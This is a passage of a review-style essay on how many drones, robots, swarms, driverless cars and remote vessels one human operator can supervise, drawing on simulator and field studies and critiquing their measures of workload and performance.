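The most demanding job was in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003). Student pilots flew simulated reconnaissance missions, once with one drone and once with two. The abstract gives 24 pilots, but the methods section lists 36, which fits the statistics.

Each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad. A mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes, each ending at a named building. On the way, the pilot looked for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges. If a gauge drifted into the red, she had about 30 seconds to notice before it reset itself. At the building, she circled it, zoomed in and answered a question, such as how many tanks stood beside it.

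Twelve pilots steered by hand and read everything from the screen. Another twelve steered by hand but heard their instructions, and an alarm sounded when a gauge failed. The other twelve typed in coordinates and left the steering to an autopilot.

| | By hand | By hand, with sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found, one drone | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Bunkers found, two drones | 40% | 28% | 79% |
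| Gauge failures noticed, one drone | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| Gauge failures noticed, two drones | 73% | 98% | 83% |

Adding a second drone did not hurt the main mission. Pilots kept to their course as well as before and reported on the named buildings about as quickly and accurately. But pilots in all three groups found a smaller share of the bunkers. Some bunkers never appeared on camera because hand-steered drones strayed off course. Of the bunkers that appeared, pilots who steered by hand without sound found 76 per cent with one drone and 52 per cent with two.

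Two drones probably still found more bunkers in total. If each drone flew its own ten legs, a pilot steering by hand found about 5.7 bunkers out of 10 with one drone and 8 out of 20 with two. With the autopilot, the totals were 9.2 and 15.8. A commander would therefore give each pilot two drones to find as many bunkers as possible, but only one if it were critical not to miss any.

Pilots without alarms also took longer to notice a failing gauge with two drones than with one. They took 10.9 seconds instead of 7.2 when flying by hand, and 11.2 instead of 8.3 with the autopilot. With alarms, they took just under four seconds in both cases. Sound helps because the pilot doesn't have to be looking at the right screen, but it works only for faults that the software can detect.

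When both screens needed attention at once, pilots often took longer than if they had finished one job before starting the other. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots lost time switching back and forth. The delay was largest for pilots who steered by hand without sound.

In an earlier experiment with one drone, alarms had done little to help pilots who were busy inspecting a target. This time the researchers offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best two pilots in each group of six, and the problem largely went away. They concluded that pilots fixate on one task partly by choice. Operators on an ordinary shift have no such prizes, so they may do worse than these pilots.

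### Search robots in teams of 4, 8 and 12

Operators have less to do if they can set a path for each robot instead of steering it. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, gave people 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots to search for disaster victims in a city. Performance improved from 4 to 8 robots but got worse from 8 to 12. Workload rose with every increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. The researchers considered this consistent with earlier studies, which had suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots for direct human control.

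The drop in performance is odd, because someone with twelve robots could park four of them and do about as well as someone with eight. People may instead have spread their attention over the whole team, or the extra robots may have distracted them even when idle.

Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, split the job to find out which part limited performance. In one condition, people only directed the robots, trying to explore as wide an area as possible. In another, they only worked the cameras, while the robots followed fixed paths similar to those people had chosen. In a third, they did both, and performance again rose up to eight robots and fell at twelve. The 2008 and 2009 papers describe this result in almost the same words, so they may report the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

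Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, concluded that navigation was the limiting factor. They recommended that software handle navigation and coordination while people search for and identify targets. Similarly, the drone pilots who had an autopilot found far more bunkers than those who steered.

Replacing live video with stored video helped less. *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) tested whether stored video would suit larger teams better, because people would not have to switch between feeds so urgently. Overall performance was very similar with both kinds of video for teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots, but people marked victims' locations slightly more accurately with live video.

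### Fourteen robots for one person or two

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo asked what a second operator would add. They tested 48 people, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The others also had eight robots that swept the ground outside for mines.

The bomb robots needed close attention. They showed only how near a bomb was, by a change of colour, and most people drove them by hand once the colour appeared. With six robots, a person working alone kept about 3.5 active on average and found 5 of the 12 bombs in 20 minutes. A pair kept about 4.4 active and found 7.1. Whetten and colleagues attributed the small gain to task saturation, because there were only five buildings to search. However, the pairs still left about five bombs unfound, so there was still work to do.

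With 14 robots, people working alone found 28 of 65 mines on average, and pairs found 30.5. The second person made more difference to a side task, answering questions that a simulated commander sent by chat every 12 or 13 seconds. Each member of a pair answered 42 per cent more questions than someone working alone. Three quarters of the people working alone said they had been unsuccessful or somewhat unsuccessful.

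The participants' running score did not include the commander's questions, so an overloaded person had good reason to ignore them. The drone pilots also kept up their performance on the main mission while doing worse on less prominent tasks. A researcher who scores only the main task could therefore overestimate how many vehicles people can properly watch.

### The estimate of five strike drones

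In their 2007 review, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and colleagues estimated that one operator could control up to five drones on strike missions like the one in Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment.

That experiment had only one fleet size, so five is a model's prediction, not an observed maximum. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (Cummings, Nehme and Crandall, 2007) describes the model, which penalizes fuel use, missed targets and the delays people cause by deciding slowly or communicating badly. To find the mission plan with the lowest total penalty, the researchers used simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes to a plan and sometimes accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre plan.

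They calculated the cost for a perfect operator and for a more realistic one whose delays add to it. For the realistic operator, the best number of drones was between two and four, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five.

The best number of vehicles also depends on the number of targets, the operating costs, and the cost of missing a target in the model. If a missed target costs a lot, the operator's delays matter more, and a different fleet size might be cheapest. Cummings and colleagues similarly note that people in the experiments coped well under low workload whatever help the software gave them, but did worse under high workload.

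### Twelve missiles or sixteen

Operators had even less to do in a Tomahawk cruise missile simulation by Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in which 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. When a new target appeared, the operator chose a missile to redirect to it. The tempo was either low or high, and messages interrupted the work.

These operators did worse with 16 missiles, so 12 was the largest number tested that they handled well. Cummings and colleagues later reported that the operators could manage up to 12, but Chen and colleagues describe 16 as the limit before performance got worse. Chen and colleagues also say, in a comparison with air traffic control, that controllers could handle 17 aircraft well, but Cummings and Guerlain had cited 17 as the number at which controllers did worse than with 10 or 11.

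Even when participants handled 12 missiles well, they often redirected one that could do the job but was not the best choice, according to Chen and colleagues. A mission score based only on whether a missile reached the target would not capture this.

### The 70 per cent figure

Cummings and Guerlain are also the source of a widely used rule that an operator's performance drops significantly when she is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. They suggested this threshold might apply to other jobs. Under this rule, she could supervise three drones that each need 15 seconds of attention in every 75, while the simple fan-out formula gives five.

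Queueing theory gives a reason to expect trouble well before 100 per cent. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and take varying lengths of time to handle:

average wait = average handling time × utilization / (1 − utilization)

If handling a request takes 15 seconds on average, the average wait is 15 seconds at 50 per cent utilization, 35 seconds at 70 per cent, 60 seconds at 80 per cent and 135 seconds at 90 per cent. The wait rises more steeply as utilization increases, but there is no threshold at 70 per cent. An operator whose drones can safely wait two minutes could be busier than one whose drones can wait only 20 seconds. The model also overstates waits for a small fleet, since a drone waiting for help doesn't usually send more requests.

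The evidence for 70 per cent as a general threshold is weak because it comes from one simulation of one job. People who had more missiles were busier but also had more to keep track of, and with only three fleet sizes, it's hard to tell which of these two factors made their performance worse. Utilization also depends on what the researcher counts as work.

Operators can become overloaded even if the fleet stays the same size. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* describes a simulation in which software proposed new plans at three different rates. Rapid replanning could create a high workload and make the system perform worse. Operators also did worse when they disagreed with the software about when to consider a new plan.

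### Comparing the counts

| Experiment | What the operator did | Vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | Steered or typed in destinations, worked the cameras, watched gauges | 1 or 2 | Main mission unaffected, but pilots found a smaller share of bunkers with 2 |
| Velagapudi and colleagues | Set paths and worked the cameras | 4, 8 or 12 | Best at 8, worse at 12 |
| Whetten and colleagues | Set paths, often drove by hand near bombs | 6 or 14 | About 3.5 of 6 active for a person alone |
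| Crandall and Cummings | Sent robots through a maze to collect objects | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Objects collected levelled off at 6 |
| Cummings, Nehme and Crandall | Changed routes and targets, released weapons | Predicted by a model | Best at 2 to 4, much worse beyond about 5 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Chose which missile to redirect | 8, 12 or 16 | Worse at 16 |

In their review, Cummings and colleagues described counts rising with automation, based on figures like these. The most vehicles one person controlled effectively was one for a small drone with manual navigation and camera work, and two with an autopilot or automatic alerts. The maximum was four in the studies by Ruff and by Dunlap, five in the strike mission, and eight for a group of munitions that searched for their own targets. It was 11 for air traffic controllers and 12 for the Tomahawk operators.

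Operators mostly managed four or five vehicles when software helped with navigation and the operator approved mission decisions. Cummings and colleagues say the number rose to between 8 and 12 only when researchers introduced veto mode for navigation or mission decisions.

Their ratings of the automation in each study suggest that the higher counts have more to do with navigation. The Tomahawk study has the highest count, and they rated its mission decisions as approval mode. Navigation was fully automatic in that study and in the one on search munitions. In the air traffic study, navigation was in veto mode and there were no mission decisions. People therefore did little of the navigation in all three studies with the highest counts, and those counts are weak evidence that a person can supervise more vehicles if the software fires unless she stops it.

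The counts are also hard to compare because they partly reflect how many vehicles researchers chose to test. The two-drone experiment could not show whether anyone could manage three. Participants in Ruff's studies had at most four drones, so some might have been able to manage more.

The missiles and search munitions were also unusual because, as Cummings and colleagues point out, they fly fast and don't come back, which leaves little time or fuel for anyone to intervene. Since they don't return, no one has to land them. The count of eight for the munitions assumes that they can find targets and divide up the work without help, which no operational system could do when the review appeared.

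A Tomahawk operator and a student pilot both "controlled" their vehicles, but the operator only decided which missile should go where. The pilot had to read coordinates, reach the building, circle it, work the camera and watch the instruments. She might also have managed 12 drones if she had only had to choose their destinations.

Each study generally used only one type of vehicle, except for the air traffic study, and the operators mostly worked alone. Real operators may have to supervise a mixture of vehicles as part of a larger team, so the counts from these studies give little idea of how many they could handle.

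### Does performance level off or fall?

If an operator can ignore vehicles she has no time for, adding more should make performance level off. Performance falls only if the extra vehicles make her handle the others worse or if neglecting them lowers the result.

Both patterns appeared in the maze experiment by Crandall and Cummings. As robots were added, the number of objects collected levelled off but the number of abandoned robots rose, so performance levelled off if measured by objects alone and fell if the cost of lost robots was included. In the strike-drone model, neglecting drones adds costs for fuel, delays and missed targets, so predicted performance falls as drones are added.

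Whether a study finds a decline in performance can also depend on which team sizes it tests. In tests with 4, 8 and 12 search robots, performance was best at eight, but the true peak could be at six or ten. A study that stopped at eight would have found only improvement. In tests with 8, 12 and 16 missiles, the decline could begin anywhere between 12 and 16.

Most of these results measure work accomplished, such as objects collected or victims found. Wickens and colleagues provide the clearest measure of problems caught, because they made gauges fail and counted how many failures pilots noticed with one drone and with two. In the autopilot group, the share noticed fell from 93 to 83 per cent, a statistically significant drop. Among pilots who steered by hand without sound, it fell from 85 to 73 per cent. This drop was slightly larger but not statistically significant, though with 12 pilots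 in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The review by Cummings and colleagues puts the capacity of a pilot with an autopilot at two drones, based on a later paper by Wickens's team. In the 2003 experiment, pilots with an autopilot completed their main mission as well with two drones as with one, but they missed 17 per cent of the gauge failures with two, compared with 7 per cent with one.

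## How can one person direct a hundred robots?

In simulator experiments, people managed at most 12 to 16 vehicles, mostly directing them one at a time. To command a hundred, a person has to give orders to groups. An operator who can look after five drones might also look after five groups of twenty, if each group needs no more attention than a single drone.

### How effort grows with the fleet

Suppose an order takes 15 seconds to give. If the operator draws one search area and the drones divide it among themselves, she needs 15 seconds whether she has six drones or a hundred. If she has to send each drone to its own area, six drones take 90 seconds and a hundred take 25 minutes. Her effort grows faster still if she has to coordinate the drones herself, for example by checking that no two routes cross, because six drones have 15 pairs of routes to check and a hundred have 4,950.

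Experiments confirm that an operator's effort can stay constant as a swarm grows. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people steered between 1 and 500 simulated robots online by sending every robot the same signal, and they needed no special training. They did better when the display of the swarm was very simple. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, covers experiments in which neither workload nor the number of instructions changed significantly with swarm size. But according to *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), mental load generally rises with the size of the swarm and the complexity of its surroundings, so operators need commands that work unchanged for a swarm of any size.

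The operator's effort stays constant as robots are added only if no single robot needs help. Suppose she starts the search with one order that takes a minute to give, and each drone has a 5 per cent chance of needing two minutes of individual attention in any ten minutes. With six drones, she would be busy for an average of 96 of the 600 seconds. With a hundred, she would need an average of 660 seconds, more than the time available. If the chance were 1 per cent, a hundred drones would need only 180 seconds on average. The gain from group commands therefore depends heavily on how reliable the robots are.

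### A swarm in a mock town

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report what they call the first human-performance results from a real swarm in a complex urban setting, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The swarm belonged to a team in OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The company Raytheon BBN led the team, which included Adams's group at Oregon State University. The measurements come from the program's final exercise, in November 2021, at a training town on the Army base at Fort Campbell.

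The swarm consisted of small drones and ground robots that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. Printed tags on walls and boxes stood for enemies, bombs, civilians and valuable targets. Some tags could disable a robot by radio, and the robot had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town, and gave orders called tactics, such as surveying a building, exploring its interior, going to a point or returning to launch. The commander could choose particular robots or name only the building and let software pick nearby robots with the right cameras. The robots planned their own routes, and a drone with a low battery could request a replacement. In Oregon State University's interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and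 adjusts it.

The team did much of the commanding before the mission by writing a plan, and the commander released its stages by pressing virtual buttons. On 16 November, the plan to launch all 91 physical vehicles contained eight tactics, so the commander had eight groups to follow at the start. Eight was also the number of individual robots that people handled best in the simulated search for disaster victims.

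### Which hundred?

According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the CCAST team designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, but its fleet for the final exercise had 183. The largest number of physical vehicles it placed in the launch area for one shift was 140, and two commanders shared that shift.

On 16 November a single commander sent out 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, over about two hours. The commander launched 74 in the first 35 minutes, before the team added any simulated vehicles. Some vehicles flew several times, and tags disabled many of them early on, so fewer were active at any moment. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, all simulated.

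Adams said in the interview that the team had deployed over a hundred vehicles at once. The paper's detailed accounts don't show one commander doing this with only physical robots. When a military force announces how many drones one operator controls, the figure could be any of these counts, so readers can learn little from it without knowing how many drones were in the air and how many staff were involved.

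### Measuring workload from the body

The team's two commanders had both helped develop the system. They had been on the project since it began in 2017 and typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues collected data on 12 shifts. Four of these took place on a rainy day, when the commanders worked from a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Every five seconds, neural networks used these signals to estimate cognitive, physical, auditory and speech load. The researchers could not measure visual load, because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. Instead they used an average from a model of a person supervising one large drone. They combined the parts as follows:

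workload = 100 × (measured load + assumed load for the missing parts) / 70.4

Here 70.4 is the highest total in that model. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

The commanders were overloaded in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1 per cent, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. There was no underload.

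These figures are doubtful because they use a fixed average for visual load. Adams and colleagues expected looking to be one of the main demands of the job, but a fixed average can't rise when the commander has too much to look at or fall when there is nothing to see, so it may have hidden both overload and underload. Other errors overstated the load. Stress raises the heart rate, and on 16 November the software rated a commander as physically overloaded when the commander was not moving enough for that to be true. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values around the average.

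| Shift | Commander | Physical vehicles available | Simulated vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 13 November | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14 November | 1 | up to 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 2 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | 2 | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |

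Overload did not rise with the number of vehicles. The largest share of overload came in the hotel, with 26 simulated vehicles, although the researchers had no speech data from that day and had to assume those values too.

### What overloaded the commanders

On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. Commander 2 was in overload for 16 per cent of that time and 5 per cent of the rest of the shift. The score peaked while the commander was working out which robots were still stuck over the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest spell of overload that day, three minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries. Group commands speed up launching robots but not finding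 out what has happened to them.

The longest spell came on 17 November, when the mobile network linking the robots kept failing. The commander was trying to get orders through to a restarted system with only 30 simulated vehicles.

Commander 1 felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles. During one test, the commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Another time, the position reports were at least half a minute out of date, and the commander said, "We were flying blind." Commander 1's answers in the paper are less reassuring than Adams's account in the interview, where she said the commanders had told her they never felt unable to continue.

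### Did one person supervise a hundred robots?

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* presents its finding without qualification. The exercise supports that finding if supervising means launching a large swarm, giving it orders and getting through a shift without being overloaded for long. Even then, the evidence comes from two people who had spent four years building the system.

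Adams and colleagues say that the commanders completed their missions, but the researchers objectively measured only workload. They give no count of targets found or missed, and they didn't compare the results with those of a smaller swarm. On 16 November the goal was to launch every working vehicle and keep activity high for half an hour. The next day, network failures kept most of the physical vehicles on the ground for an hour and a half, and once they launched, some drones of an older type fell out of the sky.

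By pointing at a robot, the commander could see an icon showing its type, equipment, battery, current task and whether its position was up to date, and a line showing its planned route. The system also announced failed tactics aloud. But the commander had no line of sight to the town and no live video, which the team had tried in earlier exercises and found of little use. There was no contact with robots inside buildings. A commander could therefore see that a drone was low on power, but would have had trouble noticing that it had photographed the wrong wall.

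The exercise also made recognition errors unlikely, because the robots read printed tags that a simple program could identify. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognize real people and objects might make more mistakes and give the commander more work. They did not plant wrong identifications or faulty robots to see whether the commander would catch them, so the study does not show how many errors one person would notice in a swarm this size.

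The commander had help from people who watched for safety in the field, changed batteries, ran the software that passed on orders, and walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled drones. A team member told the commander which plans and tactics to issue, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. Adams and colleagues do not say how many staff there were, so it is impossible to work out the number of robots per person.

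Another OFFSET team divided the work more formally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the health of the swarm, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set the objectives and did not directly control the swarm.

### Prepared plays and robots that coordinate themselves

Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, contrast two ways to run a team: an operator can attend to the robots one at a time, or choose a prepared play, assign a group of robots to it and watch for failures. Some people switch to plays on their own when they have too much to do. Goodrich and colleagues think the people who parked three robots around a maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them were inventing a simple play.

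In one experiment, 11 people each directed three robots that had to tag three opponents. Two robots had to be close to the same opponent to tag it, and a game of Tetris interrupted the player at random. Robots stayed in contact with opponents more of the time when they could wander, follow an opponent and get unstuck without orders. Another version let the player move the whole team with one command but left the robots waiting afterwards, and it did worse on this measure. A group command saves little attention if the player must then give every robot a new order.

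Another experiment showed a drawback of more capable robots. In it, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic, and the robot sometimes got stuck. Without an alert, people who had set waypoints took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot than people who were steering it directly. Those who set waypoints had turned their attention to the arithmetic, as the waypoints were meant to let them do. A beep and a flashing icon removed the difference.

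### Telling the operator where to look

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, looked at why people do worse with too many robots when they could leave some idle. They analysed 16 people who had each directed two, four, six and eight robots to collect objects from a maze. With eight robots, only three people left any unused. On average, people sent more than six into the maze in the first minute and had to spend the last minute pulling out robots that carried nothing.

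If people choose badly, software could choose for them. Crandall and colleagues built a simulation of the task and divided the eight minutes into one-minute periods. For each period, they searched for the best priority order for five states a robot could be in. The program could then show the operator which robot to help next.

This works only as well as the simulation, which assumes, for example, that the robots behave the same way and people switch between them just as quickly when the order of attention changes. Crandall and colleagues concluded that in unpredictable settings, small changes can make the computed priorities wrong, so software should guide the operator's attention but leave the choice to her. She still needs to know enough about the other robots to reject the advice. The strike-drone operators also had that choice, but they followed up too many of their display's suggestions.

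### Several operators and one fleet

With two operators, each can watch fewer robots. In the bomb and mine search by Whetten and colleagues, people in pairs each ran over 35 per cent fewer robots than people working alone. In the harder version, they rated the mental activity 36 per cent lower and the time pressure 27 per cent lower. Whetten and colleagues concluded that the pairs had spare capacity, and their simulations suggested that such teams can outperform teams working close to their limit. However, a second operator means a second salary, and in this search the pairs found only slightly more mines.

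Pairs in which one person took charge of most of the mine-sweeping robots found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. No such link appeared for bombs. The pairs chose their own roles, so the correlation may exist because more capable pairs were more likely to divide the work this way.

Operators can also share the whole fleet, like call centre staff who take whichever call comes next. In theory this shortens queues, because no robot waits for a busy operator while another is free. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) tested this with two people and 24 search robots. Teams that split the robots, 12 to each person, searched slightly more ground than teams that shared all 24, and neither found more victims. Sharing may have slowed operators because each had to work out the situation of robots the other had been directing.

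The OFFSET commanders split the town between them on the shift they ran together. Commander 1 never reached overload that day and said the arrangement had lowered the workload. Commander 2, who wore no sensors, felt busier, partly from having to explain actions that might affect the other half of town and to work out whose orders had caused what. The computer log did not record which commander issued each order, which an investigator would need to know to trace a mistake to the person who made it.

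### When commands make a swarm worse

Leaving a swarm alone can help it, whereas the usual formulas for operator capacity assume that a robot does worse the longer the operator ignores it. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied this in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, with 21 people who each guided 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the swarm had to stay together.

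The operator told the whole swarm which direction to take. Each robot misread the direction by a random amount, then averaged its heading with those of its neighbours every two seconds until nearby robots were all moving the same way. With each new order, the robots made new errors and had to start averaging again. If the operator kept changing the direction, the swarm would never settle and would be more likely to break into groups.

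Each operator did the task under three conditions. In the first, they saw the swarm and commanded it without delay. In the second, information took 10 seconds to travel each way, so they waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. The third had the same delay, but the screen showed each robot's predicted position.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of commands | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
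| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity, a mathematical measure of how well the robots are linked to one another, was higher in both conditions with a delay. Walker and colleagues attribute this to people waiting for the result of one order before giving the next.

Frequent commands weakened the swarm's cohesion, but the experiment did not show that they reduced the number of targets found. People found the most targets without a delay, when they gave the most commands. With the prediction, they gave about a third fewer commands, and the number of targets they found did not differ significantly.

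Waiting also makes supervision harder, because robots that are still agreeing on a direction can look much like robots that are going the wrong way. An operator who steps in early may disturb a swarm that was about to settle, but waiting to be sure gives a real error longer to grow.

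## How many driverless cars, ships or delivery drones can one remote operator watch?

An operator who gives group orders saves time but learns little about any one robot. This is a serious problem on public roads, where one car can block an ambulance even if the rest of the fleet is running well. Remote operators are meant to deal with such cases, but the title covers two different jobs. Some operators watch several vehicles continuously for trouble, while others respond only when a vehicle requests help. Operators who only answer requests can cover far more vehicles, but they won't notice one that is in trouble and hasn't requested help.

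### Watching three to nine cars

Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University tested continuous watching in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person could supervise ranged from two to twelve. Bogg and Birrell attributed much of the spread to experiments that mixed watching with intervening, since interventions vary so much in length and difficulty. Their 24 participants therefore only watched, and assigned any car that seemed to need help to an imaginary remote driver.

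According to *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each participant did four 15-minute trials, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 cars. A 50-inch screen showed a video from each car as it drove around a simulated Coventry. The cars often stopped, typically for about 20 seconds, at traffic lights, in congestion, or to let passengers in and out. About once every ten minutes, each car also made a longer stop that was meant to tempt the participant to call a driver. It might send a request for help, stay put after the light turned green, get blocked at a junction, or stop for no stated reason.

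Participants had three aids besides the video. A text message gave the reason for each stop, a timer showed how long it had lasted, and a coloured border showed the car's estimate of the risk. The border was green while the car was moving, amber once it had stood still for ten seconds, and red if the software could not determine whether the car could move again.

Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and participants monitored best with five to seven. They could cope with nine for a short time without a significant loss of performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage, calling drivers to cars that would have moved off by themselves. Fan-out formulas do not predict this because they leave out the harm that spare attention can do.

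*How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* (Rogerson, 2025), a news report on the study, gives an average response time of 13 seconds. It also reports that performance dropped considerably with nine cars, which seems to conflict with the paper's own summary. The two accounts may refer to different measures, or the drop may not have been statistically significant with 24 participants. Either way, participants were most aware when watching five cars, and some could probably watch more.

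The trials were also short and busy. A stop that might need a driver came up about every 67 seconds with nine cars, and about every three minutes even with three. Operators of a mature service would work shifts of several hours with much longer waits between problems, and the experiment can't show how many cars they would still be watching properly by the end.

### Stopped cars and moving cars

Every planned event was a stop, so the experiment tested whether people could tell a stuck car from one waiting at a light. It did not test whether they would notice a moving car doing something dangerous, such as drifting towards a cyclist.

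A response time of 13 seconds matters little for a stopped car because it adds only a short delay. A car travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 175 metres in that time, so a remote operator can rarely prevent a collision and the car has to avoid it on its own.

The participants mostly followed the messages from the cars. They called a driver 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help, and held back 94 per cent of the time when it did not. The second figure doesn't show how often they spotted a stuck car that had not requested help, because most stops without a request were ordinary. Suppose that out of 100 stops without a request, 90 are ordinary and 10 involve a stuck car. A participant who misses all ten stuck cars and calls a driver for six of the ordinary stops has still held back 94 per cent of the time. Bogg and Birrell's 2026 paper doesn't give a separate figure for stuck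 cars that did not request help.

### An alert that made people intervene less

Bogg and Birrell expected the amber border to help people notice stuck cars. To check, they switched it off for one long stop in each trial. Half of these stops were meant to prompt a call to a driver, and the other half needed no help.

Without the amber border, people called for a driver more often in both cases, so the alert had reduced both the unnecessary calls and the ones the researchers wanted. The researchers' explanation is that people feel a growing urge to act when a car stands still for no clear reason, and the amber border suggested that the software had registered the stop, so they could leave the car alone.

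The timer had the opposite effect, as people were more likely to call a driver the longer a car stood still, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary calls were for cars that had stopped to let passengers in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see the passengers' progress. Some asked for a camera inside the car or for more messages, though Coventry University reports that too many messages became distracting.

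Bogg and Birrell recommend that a car send a confirming message when it is performing as expected and no message when it is unsure. This would work well for a slow passenger. But software can misread a situation with high confidence, and it would then send the reassuring message when the operator most needs to look for herself.

### Three ships and twenty seconds

Ships are slower than cars, but a remote operator may still have to take the controls. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people, some navigators and some video gamers. Each participant supervised one or three simulated vessels, watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. Some had software that helped them decide what to do.

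Each participant handled a handover, in which the automation detected the problem and passed control to the operator, and then a takeover, in which the operator had to detect the problem herself. People performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds to respond than with 60, and without the decision software. The longer wait affected boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. Neither the navigators nor the gamers did better overall.

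People did worse supervising three vessels than one, but nobody supervised two or four, so the experiment doesn't show where the limit is. It also isn't a clean test of whether detecting a problem is harder than responding to an alert, because the handover always came first and people may have learned from it.

A related paper, *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024), used a virtual version of the milliAmpere2, an experimental autonomous ferry. The researchers built a Bayesian network, a model of how each factor changes the probability of an error. The time available had the largest effect on whether operators took over successfully, followed by the complexity of the task and whether they were warned beforehand. Boredom had a significant effect only in combination with the time available, and experience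 had no significant effect. The two papers share four authors and study several of the same factors, so they may rest on the same data and should not count as independent confirmations.

### Why extra seconds help more than experience

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a review of how armed forces could test AI agents, describes the time available to intervene as consistently one of the strongest predictors of taking over successfully, often more important than experience alone. It cites the two ship papers above and a third by Söffker, Bejaoui and Shyshova, also on ship navigation. "Consistently" is therefore a strong word for a finding from one field and perhaps only two sets of data.

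There is still good reason to expect it. An operator who has been watching passively has to notice the problem, work out what the vehicle has been doing, choose a response and carry it out. Practice can shorten these steps but not remove them. Richard and colleagues cite older research that found people monitoring automation detect failures later and need time to reconstruct the situation before they can act.

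Suppose an operator has 20 seconds to steer clear of a hazard and takes 13 to respond, like the people in the Coventry study. That leaves her 7 seconds to steer. A veteran who responds twice as fast has 13.5 seconds left, but a novice who takes 13 seconds to respond and has a 60-second window has 47. If the operator first needs ten seconds to finish checking another ship, she runs out of time before she has responded. This is probably part of why three vessels were harder than one.

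Experience may matter more than these studies suggest. Veitch and colleagues compared participants from two backgrounds, but did not compare beginners with people who had spent years supervising autonomous ships. Their experiment had five factors with two settings each, which makes 32 combinations, with only one participant for each. An experiment this small can detect a large effect, such as the loss of two thirds of the time, but could easily miss a moderate benefit from training.

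### What one intervention costs

In an older study of remote driving by Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, found this strikingly long and doubted that an operator could drive one vehicle for that long while monitoring the others. They acknowledged that one study isn't conclusive and that better interfaces might shorten interventions.

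*The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* (Scholtz, 2004) estimates that one operator could control two semi-autonomous vehicles, in desert or in woodland, based on intervention times and the time people needed to understand a vehicle's situation. That is well below the five cars in Coventry, where participants handed the driving to somebody else.

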